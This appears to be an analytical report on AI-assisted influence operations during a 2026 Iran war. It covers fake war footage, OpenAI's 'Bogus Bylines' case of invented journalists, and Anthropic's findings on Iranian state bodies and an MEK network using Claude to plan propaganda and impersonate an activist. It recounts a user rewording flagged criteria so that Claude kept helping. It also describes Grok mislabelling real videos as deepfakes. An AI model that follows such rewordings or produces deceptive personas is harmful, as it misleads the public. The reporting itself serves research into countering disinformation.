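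The security company Alethea found a TikTok network whose AI-generated videos of Iranian female fighter pilots got more than 25 million views within days. Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength* describes accounts created in batches, identical captions and unusual engagement. The accounts also used Iranian dissidents' hashtags, which could have buried the dissidents' own posts. That looks more political than commercial, but someone seeking views might also choose a busy hashtag.

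### How many of the fakes came from Iran

The *New York Times* counted distinct fakes instead of posts. In a 13 March article quoted in Art of the Prank's *You Say You Want a Revolution*, Stuart Thompson and Alexander Cardia identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos from the first two weeks of the war. The fakes showed explosions in Tel Aviv, Iranians mourning their dead, attacks on American ships, and soldiers protesting against the war.

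The newspaper's count of 110 fakes is compatible with Cyabra's 37,000 because thousands of accounts can post the same video. It is a minimum, since reporters can only include the fakes they find. Cyabra's total may also include material that did not involve AI. Cyabra refers to "AI-generated or manipulated narratives" in its summary, but elsewhere describes the 37,000 items only as content that promoted Iran's position.

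According to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral*, Cyabra concluded that most of the AI fakes served pro-Iranian propaganda. This conclusion is about the fakes' message and does not establish who made them. Of the 169 false claims NewsGuard identified, it traced only a handful to Iranian state media.

Much of the misleading material was not AI-generated. In early March, AFP found supporters of both sides spreading falsehoods, including old videos and footage from computer games. Brookings tried to measure AI's share of misleading posts on X using Community Notes, the corrections that users propose for other people's posts. More than 5,000 notes had mentioned AI since the start of the war, a record. Notes mentioning AI made up about 7% to 8% of all notes in the two months before the analysis, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 American election.

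Even this probably overstates how many of the posts used AI, because a note records a user's suspicion, which may be wrong. The search terms also included "bot" and "bots", so a note could count as a mention of AI when the user had only accused an account of being automated.

One group of pictures did have a documented connection to the IRGC. *Der Spiegel* removed several very likely AI-generated images from its coverage of Iran. They came from the agency SalamPix and reached German picture databases through the French agency Abaca Press. *Die Zeit*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and other outlets were also affected. The Decoder reports that an Iranian photographer admitted supplying images from an IRGC platform without labelling them as such. If newspapers published the fakes as genuine, this case reached Category Four on the Breakout Scale with only a few pictures and no fake accounts.

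### Forty-one accounts with a billion views

The accounts with the largest known audience were on X. On 15 April, ISD described two pro-Iranian networks that together had more than a billion views in the first month of the war. ISD examined only 41 accounts.

| | BRICS4CLICKS | Verified4War |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts examined | 23 | 18 |
| Views in the first month | More than 772 million | More than 370 million |
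| Reposts that came from inside the network | 82% | 91% |
| Apparent location | West Asia | Mostly South or Southeast Asia |
| Usual disguise | News outlets from several countries | News, parody or military accounts |

Cyabra's finding that TikTok dominated may partly reflect which posts it collected. In its data, TikTok had 72% of the views and X had 9.8%, or about 14 million in eight days. By ISD's count, BRICS4CLICKS alone averaged 27.6 million views a day on X over the month. ISD counted all the networks' posts, including true ones, so the figures are not directly comparable, but that may not fully explain such a large difference.

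ISD's analysts found the first accounts in X's "For You" feed, where the platform's algorithm recommends posts. They then recorded when each account had changed its name, bought a verification badge and posted the same material as other accounts. Most of the BRICS4CLICKS accounts had changed their names since the war began. The leading account in Verified4War, "Times of Iran News", had changed its name 69 times since 2021.

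Despite this evidence of coordination, ISD did not attribute either network to Iran. Iran's embassies in South Africa and Australia shared posts from BRICS4CLICKS, as did a Russian diplomat, but ISD found no other sign of state backing. It could not tell whether the owners wanted money or believed in the cause.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) found similar accounts posing as Chinese, Russian and North Korean. One invented a statement by China's foreign minister that Israel must be "dismantled". Five openly pro-Iranian accounts reposted such material 123 times, but FDD cautioned that this connection did not prove who ran the disguised accounts. Some may belong to BRICS4CLICKS, which used the same disguises.

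### Accounts that appear to post for money

X shares revenue with users according to how many people see their posts. To qualify, users need a Premium subscription, which also provides the blue verification badge. All the Verified4War accounts had Premium, and most bought the badge in February or March. Someone hoping to earn money from the war would do this, but a propagandist might also buy a badge to look trustworthy.

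The content also fits a commercial motive, since someone paid by the view has good reason to tell opponents of the war that Iran is winning, whatever he thinks of Iran. Verified4War posted questions such as "do you stand with Iran", which invite quick replies. Its most-viewed post, a rumour that Netanyahu had died, came from an account called "USA ARMY NEWS" and had 16.5 million views.

The apparent location of most Verified4War accounts also fits what Max Lesser of FDD told Tuquero about accounts in India and Pakistan that seem to post for money. VPNs can distort location data, however, and nobody outside X can see whether it paid a particular account, so the commercial motive remains an inference.

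Such accounts can help Iran without any contact with its government. Iran benefits equally from a popular fake whether a sympathiser, a contractor or a stranger looking for income posted it. But the response should depend on who posted it, because stopping payments may discourage the stranger but will hardly affect a state employee.

### Russian and Chinese amplification

Russia and China also spread Iran's messages. Graphika (2026) tracked their state media and covert accounts through the spring. When Iran's security chief, Ali Larijani, said that members of Epstein's network were planning a terrorist attack to blame on Iran, accounts that Graphika associates with Russian and Chinese state influence spread the claim. Pro-Iranian accounts in turn promoted China's rejection of American oil sanctions.

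According to Myers and colleagues, Graphika described a typical chain in which Iranian state television broadcasts something misleading, online influencers make AI-generated versions of it, and networks of Russian- and Chinese-linked bots distribute them. The influencers need not work for any government.

China's covert contribution looks small. By 17 March, Graphika had identified 26 X accounts that were probably part of Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation. They began posting about the war around 10 March, and Graphika notes that the operation is consistently slow to react to events. Other accounts in the operation replied with comments that were probably AI-generated and used casual expressions such as "pls" and "OMG". Chinese state media also took part openly. Xinhua, for example, published an AI-generated video mocking one of Trump's initiatives.

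Graphika found that Russian and Chinese operations sometimes acted in a "seemingly coordinated fashion", but this is not evidence that Tehran directed them. Russia and China had their own reasons to criticise an American war. Russian outlets could often promote real news, such as Trump's threats and the resignation of Joe Kent, his counterterrorism director, instead of inventing stories.

### The claim that Iran shot down an F/A-18

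The best-documented case of a false claim moving between these groups involved a real video. On 25 March an American F/A-18 fighter was flying low over Chabahar, a port in south-eastern Iran, and firing at a target on the ground when a missile exploded just behind it. The Aviationist (2026) compared footage from several angles and concluded that the missile narrowly missed the jet, which flew away.

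1. Someone posted the video. Within 69 minutes the claim had reached millions of people around the world, according to a *New York Times* reconstruction quoted in beSpacific's *How Iran’s Information War Machine Operates Online*.
2. The IRGC announced that it had hit the aircraft, which had then crashed in the Indian Ocean. Fars published the statement.
3. Official channels repeated the story. NDTV reproduces a post by Iran's consulate in Mumbai saying that air defences had struck the jet. Press TV posted that the IRGC had "successfully targeted" it, according to ABC News' *Videos appear to show Iranian missile nearly hitting US F/A-18 fighter jet* (2026).
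4. The Russian state broadcaster RT posted a copy with a caption crediting the IRGC, as IBTimes UK's *Was a US F18 Downed Over Iran?* reports. Pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts promoted claims about other downed jets on the same day.
5. The *New York Times* also found American influencers among those who spread the claim, some of them apparently without knowing that they were helping Iran. If any of them had a large enough following, the claim reached Category Five.

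The video's origin is less certain. Misbar's *Did a U.S. F-18 Fighter Jet Survive a Missile Strike Over Iran?* (2026) found no evidence that it had circulated earlier and concluded that official Iranian channels had shared it first. The single post may therefore have come from someone connected to the state, or an official account may have copied it from a bystander.

The video was authentic, and AI played no known part in making it. Misbar matched a mosque, a signal tower and the surrounding hills to a real place, and a second recording showed the same event from a different position. The false part was the claim that the jet had crashed, which a tool for detecting AI images would not have caught. The distant view made the claim more believable, because an explosion behind an aircraft can look like a direct hit.

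Central Command called the IRGC's announcement false and said Iran had shot down no American fighter. This did not settle whether the missile had damaged the jet. Misbar thought fragments had probably struck the tail, while The Aviationist called this speculation.

Nine days later, on 3 April, Iran did bring down an American F-15. A US official confirmed the loss, according to NPR's *A U.S. jet goes down over Iran, a U.S. official confirms* (2026). After the Americans rescued the crew, Iran's supporters exaggerated this success, as they had with the radar in Qatar. Pro-Iranian accounts claimed that Iran had also destroyed several other aircraft during the rescue, and illustrated the claim with pictures that Graphika judged likely to be AI-generated.

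### What the platforms did about labels and payments

Early in the war, X announced that users who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing it would lose their share of its revenue for 90 days. X would permanently exclude repeat violators, according to Particle.news' *AI War Fakes Flood Social Platforms During Iran Conflict*. The rule addresses the commercial motive, but X first has to recognise that a video is AI-generated. Brookings notes that X relies on metadata, which people can remove, and on Community Notes that other users have rated helpful, which are rare.

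Enforcement was uneven. ISD found unlabelled AI videos of captured American soldiers and burning jets with millions of views. One BRICS4CLICKS video of a missile attack on Tel Aviv had an AI label and still received more than 11 million views. The rule as announced would not stop the account's owner from earning money from that labelled video, and it would not apply to someone who posted the real F/A-18 video with a false caption.

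X had removed many of the accounts in both networks by mid-April, but new ones kept appearing. ISD could not tell whether X knew the accounts it removed belonged to networks. X had helped the networks grow by selling them badges and recommending their posts. During the rumours about Netanyahu's death, its chatbot, Grok, added to the confusion by labelling videos of him as deepfakes.

TikTok already required users to label realistic AI-generated content, but this did not prevent the videos Cyabra found. The company did not respond to the *New York Times*'s request for comment. Meta had reduced its spending on fact-checking and was relying more on users to add corrections, as X does. These volunteers can't be reassigned when a war begins, and most have no specialised detection tools.

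A more reliable label would record a picture's origin when someone takes or generates it. The C2PA standard does this by attaching a signed history to the file. Mahsa Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that the standard was not yet a factor in the Iran war, because most phones don't sign photographs, most AI models don't add the information, and most platforms don't show it to users.

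## Invented journalists who placed articles in real publications

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT users in Iran who had invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under the journalists' names in real publications. It called the operation "Bogus Bylines". OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also covers a Russian group that ran a fake think tank. Labels on AI videos and limits on payments to users do not affect articles that newspapers decide to print.

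The earliest known article dates from July 2025, the month after the twelve-day war, and the latest from October 2026. Publication sped up in March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

Iranian operators had used ChatGPT to write articles before, but mostly published them on their own websites. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) traced one group's articles to five websites, some of which Microsoft had already exposed. The operators of Bogus Bylines sent their work to publications with real editors and readers.

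### The seven bylines

Most of the invented journalists claimed to be American freelance writers or commentators interested in human rights and international affairs. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes the profiles behind several of them. The Jerusalem Post found some of their articles in *International Policy Digest*, the *News Register*, *Eurasia Review*, *Common Dreams* and *IA Forum*.

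| Byline | Known details of the persona | Outlets that carried the name |
|---|---|---|
| Ervin B. Hoskins | "American freelance writer" with an AI-generated portrait and accounts on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads | *Port St. Joe Star*, Daily Kos, Middle East Monitor |
| Michael Harrison | Profiles on Medium, X and Facebook; ChatGPT wrote his biography | Middle East Monitor |
| Noah Lamington | Supposedly lived in New Zealand | *International Policy Digest* |
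| Sophia Gonzalez | Supposedly a Western journalist | *News Register* |
| Ericka Feusier | Wrote about insecurity in Iraq and American unemployment | *Eurasia Review*, *Common Dreams*, *IA Forum* |
| Jenny Williams | Supposedly a Western journalist | Middle East Monitor |
| Alice Johnson | Supposedly a Western journalist | Middle East Monitor |

According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the name "Michael Harrison" had already come up in March in connection with an Iranian influence campaign that Meta stopped. The overlap suggests that the two operations shared operators or at least material, but a common name is weak evidence by itself, and neither company has named the people responsible.

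Counts of the outlets differ, although all the sources cite OpenAI. Radio Farda, the Persian service of an American-funded broadcaster, reports 12, and Mina reports more than a dozen. The *Washington Post* reported at least 20, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Some of the articles were syndicated, so the higher figure may include outlets that only republished them.

Middle East Monitor, which describes itself as supporting the Palestinian cause, published a large share of the articles, at least 21 under four of the names. That figure comes from an article on the Ukrainian news site Internetua that appears to be a translation of the *Washington Post*'s investigation.

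### From a draft to a Florida newspaper

On 22 September the *Port St. Joe Star*, a tiny weekly in Florida, published a Hoskins column warning that Americans would still be paying for the war after the fighting ended. The first four steps below describe the operators' usual method, which OpenAI could see in their requests, and the fifth describes the route this column took.

1. An operator gave ChatGPT a draft in English, with instructions in Persian.
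2. The operator named a publication and asked ChatGPT to check the draft against its submission rules. Such rules typically cover length, subject and style.
3. ChatGPT suggested changes, and the operator decided which to accept.
4. ChatGPT wrote a covering email to the editor, offering the article.
5. PeaceVoice, a small liberal think tank in Oregon that distributes opinion articles, offered the Hoskins column to the *Star*, and the *Star* printed it.
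6. Some outlets then promoted the articles on their own social media accounts. There is no report that the *Star* did so.

The second step is the most unusual. The operators used publications' submission rules, which are posted to help genuine contributors, as a checklist. ChatGPT helped them avoid submitting clumsy or unsuitable drafts, which an editor might otherwise have rejected without wondering who wrote them.

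It is less clear how much of the writing ChatGPT did. Newsroom America's summary of the *Post* story calls the articles AI-generated, while Mina and Iran Journal describe operators using ChatGPT to check and revise existing drafts. The second description fits the steps better. The operators may have written the first drafts by hand, translated them, or generated them with another AI model.

The date of the Florida column is also puzzling, because Iran Journal reports that OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August. The operators may have finished the column earlier and waited for a publication to accept it, or they may have continued with other tools. The bans did not stop the articles, the last of which appeared in October.

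### Why nobody checked the author

David Adlerstein, the *Star*'s publisher, told the *Post* that PeaceVoice had been sending him articles for years. Because of that relationship, he saw no need to check where the column came from or who Hoskins was.

Adlerstein said he seldom runs PeaceVoice columns, because his part of Florida is strongly Republican. He chose this one because it was thought-provoking and did not attack Trump harshly, which would have put off most of his readers. He would probably have rejected a more aggressive piece of propaganda. Because the column was moderate, it reached conservative readers whom an openly Iranian outlet would have struggled to reach.

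PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception. Public accounts don't describe what checks, if any, it made on Hoskins. A newspaper relies on its distributor, and a distributor may rely on a writer's earlier publications, so each organisation could easily have assumed that someone else knew the author.

A quick search would have supported that assumption. As Mina points out, an editor who looked up one of the names might have found earlier articles, a biography and several matching profiles. The operators had made the profiles themselves, and each published article made the invented journalist look more credible to the next editor.

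Editors could also have checked the location information on Hoskins's social media accounts, which indicated activity from Iran, or run his portrait through OpenAI's online verification tool, which identified it as made with the company's software. A phone call might also have helped, since the operators would have needed someone who could pass for an American. But editors would do these checks for a short opinion column only if they were already suspicious.

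The method is older than ChatGPT. OpenAI compared the seven writers to "Alice Donovan", a fictitious journalist from a Russian influence campaign in 2017, the Jerusalem Post reports. Endless Mayfly's personas also had bylines on outside websites. Editors have also caught invented writers in cases where no foreign government was suspected. In 2025 *Business Insider* and *Wired* removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard" that were apparently written by AI, and it remains unclear who was behind them.

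ChatGPT therefore mostly helped with writing fluent English and adapting articles to a particular editor's requirements. Fluent English mattered because language mistakes had helped expose earlier personas.

### Sound arguments under a false name

Mina stresses that the articles misled readers about who was making the claims, but not necessarily about the claims themselves. If the Hoskins column was right about what the war would cost Americans, it would have been just as right under an Iranian contractor's name.

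The titles that The Jerusalem Post lists are those of opinion and analysis pieces, such as "The Knesset Revolt Netanyahu Couldn't Prevent", although its headline describes the material as disinformation. *Iranian campaign planted fake articles in real U.S. publications using ChatGPT* (Mark, 2026) gives two more that a real American columnist could have written. One is about whether Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, has privatised America's Iran policy, and the other is about the collapse of the West's moral credibility.

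The false name still deceives readers about the author's interests. Readers take those interests into account because they can't check every figure in a column or know what its author left out. They would be warier of an article about the costs of the war if they knew it came from an operation in one of the countries fighting it.

A byline can also serve as a small piece of evidence about public opinion, because a column by an American freelance writer suggests that at least one American is worried enough about the war to write about it. A single operation was behind all seven invented writers, but they appeared to have reached similar views independently.

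Newspapers sometimes print articles under false names, for example by dissidents who would otherwise face arrest, but the editor normally knows who the writer is and tells readers that the name is a pseudonym. The Hoskins column deceived the editor as well. Adlerstein is unlikely to have printed the same column with a note that it came from an influence operation in Iran, which is good reason to think that the false identity helped get it published.

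The operation also harms Americans who sincerely opposed the war, because readers now know that some of the war's critics were invented. Markos Moulitsas, the founder of Daily Kos, told the *Post* that members of his site already accuse one another of being bots or fake accounts just for disagreeing. He said that an operation like this makes the problem worse and puts the community's trust at risk.

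### The comments and the inflated reports

The same operators used ChatGPT to mass-produce social media comments in Persian and English, which accounts often posted within minutes of one another. The comments cast Iran as a victim standing up to bullying, the United States as the aggressor and Israel as an untrustworthy ally, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). A smaller share were about American domestic politics.

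OpenAI found more than two dozen bursts of hostile Persian replies to posts by the broadcaster Iran International. Unlike an article in a Florida weekly, these replies were presumably meant for Iranians at home and abroad, who would open one of the broadcaster's posts and see one person after another denouncing it.

Few people responded to the comments. Most received a few likes at best, and many of those likes came from the operation's own accounts. The Storm-2035 posts that OpenAI described in 2025 had also drawn little engagement.

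The operators nevertheless had ChatGPT turn their figures into internal reports that made the work look successful. In these reports, they counted the views of the posts they had commented on instead of the views of their own comments. If a broadcaster's post had 500,000 views and only 200 people scrolled down far enough to see an operator's reply, the report would record 500,000.

The Jerusalem Post quotes OpenAI as saying that the Iranian and Russian operators both used "questionable or outright deceitful methodologies" to exaggerate their effectiveness. The operators may have wanted to impress a manager or a paying client, who would have had little means of checking their claims. If so, they were also deceiving whoever commissioned the campaign, who may have kept paying for comments that almost nobody read.

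### OpenAI's attribution

OpenAI was confident that the ChatGPT accounts originated in Iran. It said their users wrote instructions in Persian and connected through VPNs. The VPN use is weak evidence, since OpenAI blocks ChatGPT in Iran and any user there would need a VPN. Separately, location information from the social media accounts pointed to Iran or elsewhere in West Asia.

OpenAI was much more cautious about who the operators were. It said that the activity as a whole looked like the work of a commercial company running an influence campaign for hire, but that it could not identify the organisation. It attributed the operation to people in Iran but did not establish that the Iranian state ran it or paid for it. It passed information to the relevant authorities.

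Some news reports went further. The Jerusalem Post opens its article by saying that "Iran" used AI to create the journalists, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) presents the findings as an example of what state actors can do with AI.

There are reasons to suspect a state client. The Iranian government is an obvious candidate to pay a contractor for a campaign that defends Iran abroad and harasses a broadcaster the government dislikes. The operation also grew in March, when the government had cut most Iranians off from the internet. If the operators were working inside Iran then, they probably had privileged internet access, as the makers of the Lego-style videos admitted to having.

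But a politically connected business or organisation could have had the same aims and access. Explosive Media eventually admitted that the government was a customer, while nobody has produced a similar admission, a contract or evidence of payment for Bogus Bylines. The evidence supports calling Bogus Bylines an Iran-based operation, probably commercial, with an unknown client.

### How the outlets responded and how far the articles spread

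Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos told the *Post* that they had removed the articles and were reviewing their procedures. The Daily Kos articles had appeared in its community section, where members publish without prior staff review, so removing them did not amount to admitting that an editor had been fooled, whereas it did at publications that select their contributors.

PeaceVoice already prohibited AI-written submissions, and its founding director, Tom Hastings, said it tightened this policy after OpenAI contacted him. The stricter policy may catch some careless operators, but a person could still write columns under an invented name like Hoskins without using AI. Checking contributors' identities would address the problem more directly, though it would somewhat burden real writers who have good reasons for privacy.

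Earlier disclosure might also have helped. Meta removed Hoskins's Instagram account in August, a month before the *Star* printed his column, so at least one company already had doubts about him. OpenAI published the seven names only in October, and until then editors had no public list to check. OpenAI may have needed the time to trace the articles, and an earlier announcement could have warned the operators.

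OpenAI rated the articles Category Four on the Breakout Scale and the comments Category Two. Four is high for an operation of this kind. None of the five operations that OpenAI reported in May 2024 for using its models rated above Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

The Category Four rating is defensible because real publications presented the articles as genuine. Oddly, an article could reach that category on the day it appeared, even if few people read it, because the operators of Bogus Bylines skipped the scale's earlier stages by writing to editors. The case is weaker for the Daily Kos articles, because any member could have posted them.

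Nobody has published figures for how many people read the articles. One of the outlets had nearly two million followers on Facebook in August, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram. OpenAI says that articles in real media usually reach more people than social media posts alone, which is plausible. But most of an outlet's followers never see a given article, so it would be a mistake to count them all as readers, as the operators did in their own reports.

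## Iranian operations that used Anthropic's Claude

OpenAI could read the requests behind Bogus Bylines but could not identify the company or its client. Four weeks earlier, Anthropic had linked three Claude accounts to named Iranian propaganda bodies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September. The report also describes a network that imitated a real Iranian activist, but attributes that network to people connected with an exiled opposition group.

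The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and these are the two cases about Iran among its nine influence operations. Other chapters describe Iranians using Claude to track American warships and for domestic surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) covers the surveillance. Mina notes that the users in the Iranian cases included political adversaries, and that there is no evidence of a single operation.

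### The three state bodies

Anthropic traced each of the three accounts to a different institution.

| Institution | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|
| Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), part of the Ministry of Culture and Islamic Guidance | A nine-part plan for influence abroad and a full plan for the Supreme Leader's funeral, both with official ICCO branding |
| Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, a province in the north-east | A "cognitive warfare" command room in a seminary in Mashhad, whose leaders ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh ("Catapult") |
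| Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization | A director-level official whose account produced messages in the voice of an IRGC spokesperson and false claims credited to Western research institutes |

The Islamic Propaganda Organization also owns the *Tehran Times*, the newspaper that posted the fake radar picture.

The users called their work "soft war" or "cognitive warfare", meaning a non-military plan to shape opinion at home and abroad. Iranian officials had earlier used "soft war" to describe what they thought foreign governments were doing to Iran. The users also cited a state doctrine called "Jihad al-Tabyin", or explanatory jihad, under which propaganda is a religious and strategic duty.

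Much of Claude's work for the Iranian operations was office work. It drew up operating manuals, sets of code-named projects, rules for personas and schedules for promoting posts. It also helped compile databases of foreign officials and Iranian opposition figures. Anthropic says this work would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office. That is plausible, but the plans are mainly evidence of ambition, since an organisation can write a nine-part plan and carry out very little of it.

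### How they disguised the source

The ICCO user wrote that the role of its cultural attachés, the diplomats who handle cultural relations, was "not to be the narrator, but the director". The plan required its messages to appear to come from other people, whereas Iran's embassies mocked Trump under their own names.

Anthropic's account of the Mashhad operation suggests that it worked roughly as follows.

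1. Iran's security services published reports and bulletins.
2. The operators rewrote them for particular audiences. Across the three accounts, Claude did this kind of work in Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and the users planned to cover 20 languages.
3. Dozens of activists in several provinces published the results under personas that had no visible link to the security services.
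4. The operators paid to promote the posts on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, including channels tied to the IRGC.

As with the seven invented journalists, readers could mistake a single source for several independent ones. Claude could also word each version differently, so the text search that exposed IUVM Press would be less useful here.

The users also had Claude write posts that appeared to come from foreign writers or independent news sources, and plan hashtag campaigns that looked as if ordinary citizens had started them. Some of the network's material attacked the Bahá'ís, a religious minority that Iran persecutes.

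In a campaign about the 2026 war, the Bina account attributed false claims to three American research institutes, CSIS, Brookings and RAND. Readers can check such claims on the institutes' websites, which makes them easier to expose than a persona. Anthropic treats the messages written in the voice of an IRGC spokesperson as a way of making state messaging look more credible, but an official at a state propaganda body could also have been drafting statements for the real spokesperson.

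The operators distributed material on Iranian messaging platforms such as Eitaa, Bale and Rubika, and on X, Instagram, Telegram, TikTok and YouTube. Anthropic's clearest example of distribution is IRGC-aligned channels on Eitaa, whose audience is Persian speakers in Iran. This fits Mahsa Alimardani's view that Iran's information operations most consistently target its own population.

### How firm the link to the state is

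Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, so the users connected through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers. But they repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their job was, and some of their documents had the institution's name in the footer. Public sources confirmed the roles of the people leading the Mashhad command room, and both public sources and account data pointed to the official at Bina.

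This is good evidence because people asking for help with paperwork have little reason to invent an employer, and the public sources provide a separate check. But Anthropic has not published the conversations or named the individuals, so outsiders cannot repeat the check. Anthropic also gives no confidence level for this attribution, although it does for several others.

According to Anthropic, each user worked "within or on behalf of" the institution, so each could be an employee or a contractor. It is also unclear who approved the campaigns. Still, the evidence of state involvement is much stronger than for Bogus Bylines or the Instagram networks that Meta removed, because neither OpenAI nor Meta could name an Iranian institution.

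### Instructions stored in files

A language model normally starts each conversation with no record of the previous one, so an operator who wants a consistent political line has to retype the instructions every day or store them in a file. Anthropic found influence operations, not all of them Iranian, that reused such files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

1. Someone who knows the organisation's politics writes a file. It sets out what the organisation believes, which words to avoid, which sources to use and how to keep the accounts from being detected.
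2. Software adds the file to every request, so the model reads the rules before it reads the task.
3. A less experienced worker supplies a news story and says who the post is for.
4. The model produces a draft that follows the rules. If an editor dislikes something, he changes the file, and the correction applies to every later draft.

Deciding what to say and how to say it is slow but happens only once, so a few people can keep up a steady output. New workers need little training, and the rules remain when someone leaves. The people producing the posts don't have to coordinate or even know about one another.

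Anthropic describes this in most detail for the opposition network, where several people used an AI agent called "Viktor". Each workspace had its own long-term memory files, which let the agent keep producing content without someone directing every session. One user loaded the group's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others. The three state-linked users had Claude write manuals and persona systems that could serve the same purpose, but there is no report that the users loaded these into later sessions.

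Another Iranian user, who worked in the same place as one of the surveillance units, stored instructions in Claude's custom "skills", a feature for repeated tasks. The user cloned the "voices" (presumably the writing styles, since Claude writes text) of three Iranian writers and prepared messages in advance for the Supreme Leader's succession. Anthropic is highly confident that the surveillance units were associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies, but it treats this user as a separate actor.

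Stored instructions can also help investigators. The people in the opposition network shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, but Anthropic found the same working rules in all their workspaces.

### The imitation of an activist on Telegram

The opposition group is the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, usually known as the MEK. Its political front is the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), led by Maryam Rajavi. The MEK wants to overthrow the Islamic Republic and also opposes the return of the Pahlavi monarchy.

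According to Anthropic, a user in the network had the agent clone the personal Telegram account of a real activist. Claude read roughly 8,400 of the activist's posts to learn how he wrote, and the user told it in Persian that it was now the activist. It then took part in live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. As far as the company knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was helping to write the replies.

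The invented Texans and Scots started with no followers, but the activist's contacts already knew him, and familiar phrasing would have made them less likely to suspect anything. Anthropic does not say whether the activist knew about the imitation. If he had agreed to it, his contacts would still have been deceived, but he would not have been a victim.

The impersonation accounts also sent an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The network collected material from over 500 social media channels and sorted people in Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. It analysed about 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of named individuals.

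The likely purpose was to tailor messages to them. Iran's government treats the MEK as a terrorist organisation, so someone who thought he was chatting with a friend may have unknowingly taken a serious risk. Anthropic says the network used the agent to recruit inside Iran but does not report that anyone joined.

The network's public material was more conventional. The network promoted Rajavi's ten-point plan with AI-generated presenters who looked like ordinary Iranians and spoke Persian, and it hid that they were artificial. Groups of Instagram accounts coordinated their posting times and avoided mentioning the MEK in their first posts so that the posts would look like neutral news. The network also spread a fabricated video attacking a member of the Pahlavi family and changed the 2022 protest slogan, "Woman, Life, Freedom", to the MEK's "Woman, Resistance, Freedom".

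### Who was responsible for the MEK network

Anthropic found that at least four of the people running the campaign worked for official NCRI media outlets. A committee approved content, and the users often mentioned the MEK's leadership and used the phrase "per our contract". The company thinks someone was probably assigning the work centrally, but it could not verify how much the leadership controlled.

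A few days after the report, Hanif Heidarnejad wrote in a Persian column for the news site Gooya that the MEK had not yet taken a position on it. He also recalled that in April 2021 Facebook had removed 128 accounts, 41 pages and 21 groups that it linked to the MEK in Albania, where the group has its main camp. The earlier case makes the new attribution more believable, though it doesn't show that the same people were involved.

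In October the NCRI's website publicised OpenAI's findings about the invented journalists. In *Iran's Propaganda Machine Has Found a New Tool*, Kia (2026) attributed the journalists to the Iranian propaganda apparatus, going further than OpenAI had.

Eleven days later, a site sympathetic to the MEK criticised an article in the magazine *Responsible Statecraft* about the group's use of AI. Aslani (2026), in *Responsible Statecraft's selective attack on Iran's opposition conceals Tehran's AI operations*, argued that allegations against the opposition can overshadow what the Iranian government has done. Anthropic's findings cover both sides, so this is not a good objection to them, though it may be a fair complaint about the magazine.

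In June, Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user had created more than 255 fake Iranian social media identities and had Claude write posts as both supporters and opponents of the Iranian government. Anthropic caught this at the pilot stage and does not think anyone had used the identities. Even so, the case shows why investigators can't assume that Tehran is behind every fake account that supports the government.

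### What Claude refused

Anthropic reports no refusals by Claude in its descriptions of the three state bodies and the MEK network. Claude may have refused some requests, but it evidently fulfilled many. Anthropic stopped both operations by banning their accounts.

Claude refused explicit requests for propaganda and profiling from the Iranian surveillance units. It probably accepted other requests largely because their purpose was less obvious. A posting schedule or a staff manual looks like ordinary office work, and any press office might ask for a bulletin to be rewritten for readers in Malaysia. In a Russian case, Claude objected to the political criteria in a scheme for scoring journalists. The user then gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them.

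### Breakout ratings and audiences

Anthropic rated the three state-linked operations Category Three on the Breakout Scale and the MEK network Category Two.

The higher rating seems generous. The main evidence of a breakout is that IRGC-aligned channels carried the material on Eitaa and elsewhere, but the Mashhad operators were already paying for promotion on such channels, whose followers presumably supported the IRGC anyway. Category Two would fit this evidence at least as well.

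The MEK network could use television, satellite and shortwave radio, but these belonged to the NCRI. Material that an organisation broadcasts on its own stations has not spread beyond its own channels, even if many people hear it. Anthropic could not confirm how much genuine engagement the network's other accounts attracted.

Anthropic reports that most of the content in the nine influence cases drew little or no authentic engagement, and that it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. It published no view counts for the Iranian material. Anthropic can see someone plan a campaign in Claude, but it relies on public sources and other companies to learn what happens to the posts afterward. Meta can see how people respond to a post, but usually not how the operators wrote it.

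Operations reached the largest real audiences when state media distributed their content. In the clearest examples, both Russian, one user prepared material for a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast it daily, and another wrote captions and scripts for RT's international television service. Iran has comparable outlets, including Press TV, but Anthropic does not report that any of them broadcast what the three Iranian users wrote with Claude.

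## How the cases compare: aims, audiences and effects

The table lists the main cases from the war. Its last column mixes views, followers and articles, because investigators measured different things.

| Case | Publisher | What AI did | What was false | Attribution | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar picture | *Tehran Times* | Altered a real satellite photograph | Content | Certain for the newspaper, but the maker is unknown | More than 950,000 views of one post |
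| Minab backpack | Embassy in Austria | Generated the picture | Content | Certain for the embassy, but the maker is unknown | No published figure |
| F/A-18 "shootdown" | IRGC, Press TV and a consulate | No known part | The claim attached to a real video | Certain for the claim | Millions of people within 69 minutes |
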